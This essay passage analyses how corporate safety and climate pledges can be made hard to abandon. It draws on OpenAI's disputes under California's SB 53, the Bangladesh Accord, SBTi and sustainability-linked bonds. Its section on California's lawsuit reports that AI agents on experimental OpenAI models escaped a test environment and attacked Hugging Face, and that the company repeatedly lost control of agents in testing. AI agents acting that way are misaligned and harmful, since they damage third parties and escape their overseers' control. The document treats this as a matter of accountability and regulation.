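The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. The first dispute was over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Midas said that under the Preparedness Framework, this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place.

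OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently for long periods, an ability it believed the model lacked. It published this clarification in the model's accompanying safety report, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

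OpenAI may have meant this from the start, but it explained the rule only when it released the first model to which the rule might apply, so it can't expect outsiders to take its word for it. The narrower reading also depends on a judgement that is hard to check, since OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence and relied on indirect tests. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

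The second accusation, made in September, concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI had said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and place it in one of three tiers for each. But its reports on the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

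OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. The assessment addresses part of the complaint, because it shows that OpenAI tested for some of the same dangers. But Midas points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

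Even if Midas is right, the size of the fine is uncertain because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum is $3 million if each of the three releases is one violation, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers counts separately for each release. Tyler Johnston, who founded Midas, has called a violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

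### Does California's lawsuit depend on broken pledges?

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its next move against OpenAI, California opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

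California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

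Part of the case rests on what OpenAI had promised. Bonta says the company misled the public by repeatedly giving assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. He also accuses it of failing to follow its own internal policies. As in the FTC's deception cases, this part depends on whether the company's statements matched its conduct.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a pledge, so a company that had never published a safety policy could still face it if its experiments endangered other people's computers. The Dutch case against Shell also relied on a general duty, but the appeal judges could not determine how much Shell had to cut its emissions. Bonta may have an easier task because he can point to a particular attack and victim.

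OpenAI said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that all major AI laboratories have identified, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office on safety standards for the whole industry (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Even if other laboratories have the same problem, that is a weak defence for a company whose agents attacked somebody, though it may be a reason to regulate them all.

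Bonta had also obtained a safety promise from OpenAI a year earlier. The company negotiated with his office while it was restructuring in 2025, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) reported concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". An agreement with California is harder to abandon than a blog post, but a general promise to prioritise safety would be hard to enforce without more specific terms.

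### OpenAI pauses and asks for stricter rules

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, a step that the leading companies had been unwilling to keep promising. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI describes its new rules in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must also prepare a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough. Models need a review before they move from research to use by staff, and another before release.

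These pauses show that a leading developer can stop on its own for a short time. They are weaker evidence against Anthropic's argument, which was about pauses that might last months or years while competitors caught up. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart, and by September it was under investigation. Fear of further incidents or government action may have influenced it more than any earlier pledge.

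OpenAI has also changed its position on regulation. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation and for government help in negotiating an international slowdown with China. A company in trouble may hope to shape rules that are coming anyway, as in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model. A law that binds every developer would also remove the disadvantage of being the only one to stop. Barmann reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a broad federal bill that is still before Congress.

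## What makes a pledge hard to walk back?

A federal law could bind every AI developer at once, but a voluntary pledge depends on its own design to keep companies from dropping it. In the earlier model, a company gains by dropping a pledge when the saving, S, exceeds p × L, where p is the chance that someone who matters notices and L is the company's loss if they do. Registers and reporting duties raise p, while contracts and financial penalties mainly raise L. The American chemical industry's pledge had almost none of these features, so its record is a useful baseline.

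### Responsible Care, a pledge without penalties

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme to improve its members' safety and environmental performance. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

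Every member had to adopt six codes containing over 100 management practices. A company needed a programme for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much waste to cut. It also graded its own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so for breaking the codes.

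King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than others in their sector. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members in any test, and in some tests they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is uncertain, because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions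 by nearly half, and the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it.

King and Lenox suggest that such a programme can act as a "smoke screen". Before it existed, outsiders could learn something from how each company responded to criticism. Afterwards, good and bad companies could all point to the same codes. A pledge that nobody checks can therefore lower p.

They concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can inspect companies and impose penalties. A trade association is badly placed to do this, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. The American nuclear industry's safety institute had the backing of a federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown after the institute revealed its own assessment. Medical journals played a similar role by refusing to publish unregistered trials. By 2002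 the chemical industry had also added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### A register that shows who dropped out

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approved Air New Zealand's abandoned target, keeps a public register of corporate climate pledges. A company usually commits to setting a target first, then has 24 months to submit one for approval. Until early 2023, SBTi deleted companies from the register if they missed the deadline. It now keeps their names and marks them "Commitment Removed". In *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*, Kaspereit (2025) reconstructed the register from monthly copies in the Internet Archive. He found that a researcher using only the current version could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early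 years.

In March 2024 SBTi applied this rule to net-zero commitments from its largest campaign, which 1,045 companies had joined between 2019 and 2021. SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign* (2024) analyses 971 of these companies. It reports that 818 (84%) had set a target or were having one checked, but 284 (29%) had lost at least one commitment. The two groups overlap because some companies set a target for the next five to ten years but failed to submit one for net zero. These companies made up 60% of those that lost a net-zero commitment.

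The register made these failures easy to report because journalists could now read the names off a list instead of comparing old reports. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* named Microsoft, Unilever, Diageo, Marks & Spencer and Procter & Gamble among the companies removed. By contrast, the press had almost entirely overlooked the missed 2020 targets that Jiang and colleagues studied.

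Companies gave SBTi various reasons. In a survey of 239 participants, 54% called scope 3 emissions a barrier to setting a net-zero target. Some companies said they lost track of the commitment when staff left, and at least one updated its nearer target without realising that its net-zero commitment was about to expire. Others could fairly blame the rules. edie's *Why are businesses struggling to verify their science based net zero targets* points out that SBTi published its guidance for farming and forestry emissions in September 2022, when many companies had been in the campaign for more than two years. But they had chosen to commit before they knew what that would involve.

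Of 62 companies that answered SBTi's questions but had not submitted targets, 92% said they still intended to set one, though companies that had given up were probably less likely to reply. Companies can return at any time, and SBTi changes the label once it has approved their targets.

Readers can learn little about a company's emissions from the label "Commitment Removed." Microsoft insisted in *On Science Based Targets Initiative's removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that its goals for 2030 had not changed and that it still had an approved near-term target. The label alone does not distinguish a company in that position from one that has abandoned its climate plans. It may also reflect a lack of resources. All 31 Finnish and Italian companies in the campaign set targets, but only five of the 18 from Pakistan did.

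Some companies also escaped the label. SBTi left about 75 companies out of its analysis, including some that "withdrew silently" during the grace period before the new policy applied. Announcing a register's rules in advance gives companies time to leave quietly. Although the register clearly raises p, there is little evidence that the companies it exposed lost customers or investors.

### A duty to publish and explain changes

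Tatlow's recommendations for reporting changes to targets would bring some of the same openness to companies' own reports. Publicizing a change as much as the original promise would probably raise p the most, because it would reach people who never read sustainability reports.

Tatlow contrasts climate targets with financial accounts, which companies have to prepare under strict standards. Most countries have no equivalent for climate pledges, so a company can ignore her recommendations. California's SB 53 requires companies to explain changes, but it applies only to large AI developers.

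Even a contract that requires progress reports does not guarantee that they appear. *Binding Commitments and Credit Spreads in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, by Long, Mohaddes and Ul Haq, studied more than 800 bonds whose terms depend on the borrower meeting sustainability targets. It examined 419 cases in which a required progress report was late or missing for the first time, and found that bond prices reacted little and unevenly. Investors could see that a report was missing, but most apparently didn't think this changed the bond's value much.

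When companies did report, they were often frank about falling behind. Of the 531 yearly observations in which a company's progress was clear, 58% showed it behind on its targets. Jiang and colleagues found far less candour among companies whose 2020 targets had no contract behind them, although the two samples measure different things. A duty to report can therefore lead companies to disclose bad news, but someone still has to act on it. Companies also write their own explanations, so they can satisfy a request for reasons without giving very good ones, as Shell did when it cited "uncertainty in the pace of change".

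### A contract that unions can enforce

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. The next month, clothing brands and two global trade unions, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It was a binding contract, unlike most corporate codes. Brands had to make their suppliers repair dangerous factories by fixed deadlines, and had to agree to commercial terms that let the suppliers afford the work. If a brand failed, the unions could take it to arbitration, where a private tribunal issues a decision that courts can enforce.

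This arrangement raised both p and L. The unions had helped write the rules, had members in the industry and had access to inspection results, so they were much more likely than a shopper to notice a breach. They could also seek money and an order to comply, instead of organising a boycott.

The unions used the clause in 2016 against two brands, accusing them of failing to get factories repaired on time. One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. The second agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions, according to IndustriALL. The repair money averages about $13,000 a factory. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that both brands had met all the terms by July 2018, when the tribunal closed the cases.

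Neither case produced a ruling on what the Accord required. The tribunal kept the brands' names confidential and let little information about the proceedings become public, according to Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*. A brand that broke its pledge therefore risked a payment but little public embarrassment. Secrecy may have made settling easier, but it also reduced the deterrent for other brands.

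The Accord can be roughly compared with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a rival programme that Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up in 2013. The Alliance also inspected factories and published the results, but gave unions no comparable right to take a member to arbitration. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of the necessary repairs. The Accord's figure was about 90% at around that time.

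These figures cast doubt on the idea that only a binding contract could have got the repairs done. They don't show that the Alliance worked better, because each programme measured its own progress and the Accord covered more than twice as many factories. Both groups worked under intense international attention and could stop buying from factories that refused to cooperate. The Accord's advantage was that the unions could still act if a brand lost interest once that attention faded. That protection was limited because the original contract ran for five years and a brand could decline to sign the next one.

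### Bonds that cost more when a company misses its target

A company can also agree to pay its lenders more if it misses a target. A sustainability-linked bond usually does this by raising the interest rate if the borrower hasn't met the target by a set date. If the increase is 0.25 percentage points on a €1 billion bond, a miss costs €2.5 million a year until the bond matures. An outside verifier normally checks the result, so a company that misses is almost certain to pay. But if reaching the target would cost €10 million a year, missing it is still much cheaper.

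Enel, the Italian energy company that issued the first sustainability-linked bond in 2019, became the best-known company to pay extra interest for missing a target. According to its *Sustainability-linked financing report*, it had aimed to cut its emissions from power generation from 229 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2022 to 148 grams in 2023. Missing that target raised the interest rate by 0.25 percentage points on €5.75 billion and $4.75 billion of bonds, which works out at about $27 million a year. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* put the total extra interest at roughly €83 million, the largest penalty in the market at the time.

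Enel blamed the European energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which was reasonable because governments' response to the crisis had delayed the closure of coal plants. In 2024 Enel reported emissions of 101 grams, far below that year's target of 140. Under the usual terms, success after the test date does not bring the interest rate back down. Enel was therefore penalized for a delay partly outside its control, but it also admitted its miss, paid for it and kept cutting emissions, which is more than most companies with lapsed 2020 targets did.

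The size of a penalty depends on what a company's lenders will accept. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Enel had linked a €13.5 billion credit line to the same target, but that the interest rate increase on it was only 0.05 percentage points.

*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) gives the strongest evidence that these bonds work. It compares changes in emissions intensity at companies that issued one with changes at companies that had not, and finds that issuers then cut theirs about 7 percentage points a year faster. The average company was cutting by about 6% a year, so the effect seems too large for such small penalties to have caused on their own. A company that already plans to close a coal plant has good reason to issue a bond that rewards it for doing so, and comparing issuers with other companies cannot fully correct for this.

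Other research describes how companies weaken the penalty before they sign. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, studied 208 bonds and found that the test date came, on average, 57% of the way through the life of bonds with interest penalties, compared with 36% for bonds that instead cut the interest rate for success. A later test leaves fewer years in which the penalty applies. On a ten-year bond of €1 billion, a penalty of 0.25 points costs €12.5 million if the test comes after five years but only €2.5 million if it comes after nine.

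Larger penalties also tended to come with later tests, with each extra 0.25 points associated with a delay of about 11% of the bond's life. If the borrower in this example accepted a 0.5-point penalty but delayed the test by that much, its maximum cost would rise to €19.5 million instead of €25 million. Ul Haq and Doumbia found that heavy emitters were especially likely to choose late dates.

A borrower may also be able to avoid the penalty by repaying the bond early. The research firm BloombergNEF found that a quarter of these bonds allowed repayment before any penalty applied, according to Bloomberg's *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties* (2023).

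A company can sometimes profit from a promise it doesn't keep. Ul Haq and Doumbia cite a study by Kölbel and Lambillon in which issuers saved an average of 0.292 percentage points in interest compared with ordinary bonds, while the average penalty for breaking the promise was only 0.266 points. Berrada and colleagues object that this overstates the gain, because investors may accept a lower rate at first in return for the chance of a higher one later. But using a stricter test, they still found that 36% of bonds were overpriced, meaning investors had paid more than the bonds would have been worth even if the penalty were certain.

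Long and colleagues found that borrowers paid less interest if their bond had a penalty clause, but a larger penalty did not reliably lower the rate further. Companies that want the discount therefore have another reason to keep penalties small. In the sample of 561 bonds, the median penalty was 0.1 points, and at least a quarter had none.

The targets can be weak too. InvestmentNews' *Sustainability-linked bond market worth $280B isn't working* reports that the Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit, judged more than 80% of 768 bonds to be out of line with global climate goals. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets. Good* argues that the growing number of misses shows that the targets aren't all easy. Both can be right, since a target may be hard for a company to meet and still fall short of what the climate requires.

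Paying the penalty to bondholders is also odd, because they earn more if the company misses its target. IPE (2025) reports that many responsible investors have avoided these bonds for that reason. Sending the money to a climate fund would solve this, but bondholders would then have less reason to check the result.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Some companies would keep a pledge if their competitors did the same. Suppose several restaurant chains promise to buy better chicken, which costs each of them £5 million a year. If one chain leaves while the others stay, it saves £5 million and might also win £10 million of business from them by charging less. If each chain has promised to stay only while the others do, the others leave too, and the first to leave saves only the £5 million. The condition reduces the gain from leaving first and protects each chain from being the only one paying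 for better chicken.

The same condition lets the whole group retreat if any large member leaves for some other reason. The American distillers had no such formal clause but behaved much as if they did. Once Seagram was advertising on television, its rivals saw little point in staying off it. Anthropic's old exception for competitors without equivalent protections had a similar weakness, and it would also have left Anthropic to judge whether a rival's protections were equivalent.

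A pledge that takes effect only once enough others have joined is harder to walk back than one that lapses if others leave. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty between governments, took effect only once at least 55 countries had ratified it, including developed countries that produced 55% of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Early signatories therefore did not have to act alone, and one country's departure would not have released the rest. But a threshold can prevent a pledge from taking effect. The European Union offered to raise its planned emissions cut for 2020 from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable promises, but it never judged that they had.

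### Irrevocable licences

A company that promises to let others use something can give them a legal right that it can't take back. The computer makers in the Negotiated Data Solutions case lacked such a right, because they had relied on a letter instead of signing licences.

In 2018 the software company Elastic promised never to change the licence on the open-source code of its search program. It broke that promise in 2021 by releasing new versions under more restrictive terms. But it could not withdraw the licence on versions it had already released, so Amazon used the last of them to create a competing program, OpenSearch. Elastic therefore gained less from breaking its promise than it would have if users had also lost the old code.

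A pledge has to be precisely worded to be hard to walk back. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons*, had long let other companies build on its rules under a "perpetual" licence. In early 2023 it tried to replace that licence, and publishers discovered that "perpetual" might not mean "irrevocable". After widespread protests, the company released its core rules under a Creative Commons licence that is expressly irrevocable.

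This method suits promises to share or not to sue. It can't make a company keep a promise to cut its emissions or test an AI model, because those promises require the company to keep doing something. It also protects only what the company has already released.

### Do strict pledges drive companies away?

The main objection to all these features is that companies will sign fewer pledges or promise less. That would not necessarily make strict pledges worse. If 100 companies join a loose pledge and each cuts its emissions by 2,000 tonnes more than it otherwise would, the total is 200,000 tonnes. A strict pledge that achieves 10,000 tonnes per company needs only 20 members to match that. But if strictness reduces membership to ten, the total falls to 100,000 tonnes, half of what the loose pledge achieves.

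The Bangladesh Accord is a good test of whether an arbitration clause deters companies, because brands could join a softer alternative, the Alliance. Gap said at the time that it would sign the Accord if the rules for taking disputes to court were changed, and it joined the Alliance instead, so the clause deterred at least one large company. Yet about 200 brands signed the Accord, according to The Independent's *Trade unions reach $2.3m settlement on Bangladeshi textile factory safety*, while fewer than 30 belonged to the Alliance. Public anger after Rana Plaza probably made it unusually hard for brands to refuse, and the same contract might have attracted far fewer of them without it.

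SBTi's register doesn't seem to have deterred companies either. The number with approved targets rose by 102% from 2022 to 2023, when SBTi began marking removals. SBTi's *Target dashboard* now lists 11,860 companies with approved targets, but only 2,766 of them have net-zero targets, which are more demanding. The risk of joining was also mild, since a company that loses its commitment can come back.

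Annual sales of target-linked bonds in Europe fell from €44 billion in 2021 to €16 billion in 2025, while those of green bonds rose from €246 billion to €294 billion, according to the *ESG Finance Report* (2026) from AFME, a European financial industry association. A green bond limits what the company can spend the money on but usually carries no penalty for missing a target, so companies appear to be avoiding penalties.

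Sales began falling in 2022, two years before Enel announced its penalty, which counts against that explanation. Investors may instead have stopped trusting bonds with weak targets and escape clauses. If so, stricter terms might have helped the market. Borrowers paid less interest on bonds with a penalty clause, which suggests that investors value some enforcement.

Loosening a pledge's rules doesn't guarantee participation. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance relaxed its commitments in April 2025, and banks continued to leave. The evidence that strict rules discourage participation is weaker than the evidence that they lead companies to promise less. Borrowers who accepted larger penalties tended to push back the date when their targets would be tested, and AI companies have reason to write modest safety frameworks now that California can fine them for breaking their own rules. A strict pledge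 therefore has to set a minimum target and a deadline as well as a penalty, or companies can make up for a stricter penalty by choosing an easier promise.

### Leaving room for honest revision

A pledge that never allows changes is also a bad idea. Prices, technology and scientific knowledge change over a decade, and a company may discover its original plan does more harm than good. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* quotes King, who says the more effective programmes have forums for negotiating new rules, as well as outside pressure and impartial checks.

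The simplest safeguard is to state in the original pledge which reasons would justify revising it. Suppose Air New Zealand had said in 2022 that new aircraft would provide 10 percentage points of its promised 28.9% cut, and that the target would fall in proportion if they arrived late. If an auditor then confirmed that only half would arrive by 2030, the target would drop by 5 points to 23.9%, and the airline would still have to meet it instead of withdrawing the whole target.

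The company should not be the only judge of whether its exit condition has been met. An auditor can check a condition based on the number of aircraft, but vaguer ones such as "supportive government policy" would be open to dispute. The Amazon soy traders had a vague exit condition of this kind, and nobody had to certify that Brazil's other forest protections were good enough before the traders left.

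A notice period would also make a pledge harder to walk back. If the manufacturer in the earlier example saves $4 million a year by dropping its pledge, two years' notice would cost it $8 million and give customers and campaigners time to respond. The company would have to publicize the notice fully and be banned from advertising the pledge during those two years. Otherwise, it could keep gaining goodwill from a promise it had already decided to abandon.

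The table compares the main features, from public registers to irrevocable licences.

| Feature | How it works | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register of removals | Raises p | The press named companies after SBTi removed commitments from 284 participants | Marks a missing submission, not a failure to cut emissions |
| Duty to publish and explain changes | Raises p | 58% of clear progress reports on target-linked bonds showed the company behind | Reports may not appear, and companies write their own explanations |
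| Binding contract | Raises p and L | Two brands settled arbitration cases under the Bangladesh Accord | Secret proceedings and a fixed term; the non-binding Alliance reported similar repairs |
| Higher interest after a missed target | Raises p and L | Enel paid; bond issuers cut emissions intensity faster than other companies | Small penalties, late test dates and early repayment |
| Condition that rivals also comply | Lowers S | Kyoto's threshold spared early signatories from acting alone | May never take effect, or may let everyone leave together |
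| Irrevocable licence | Lowers S | Amazon could keep using Elastic's old code | Covers only permissions the company has already given |
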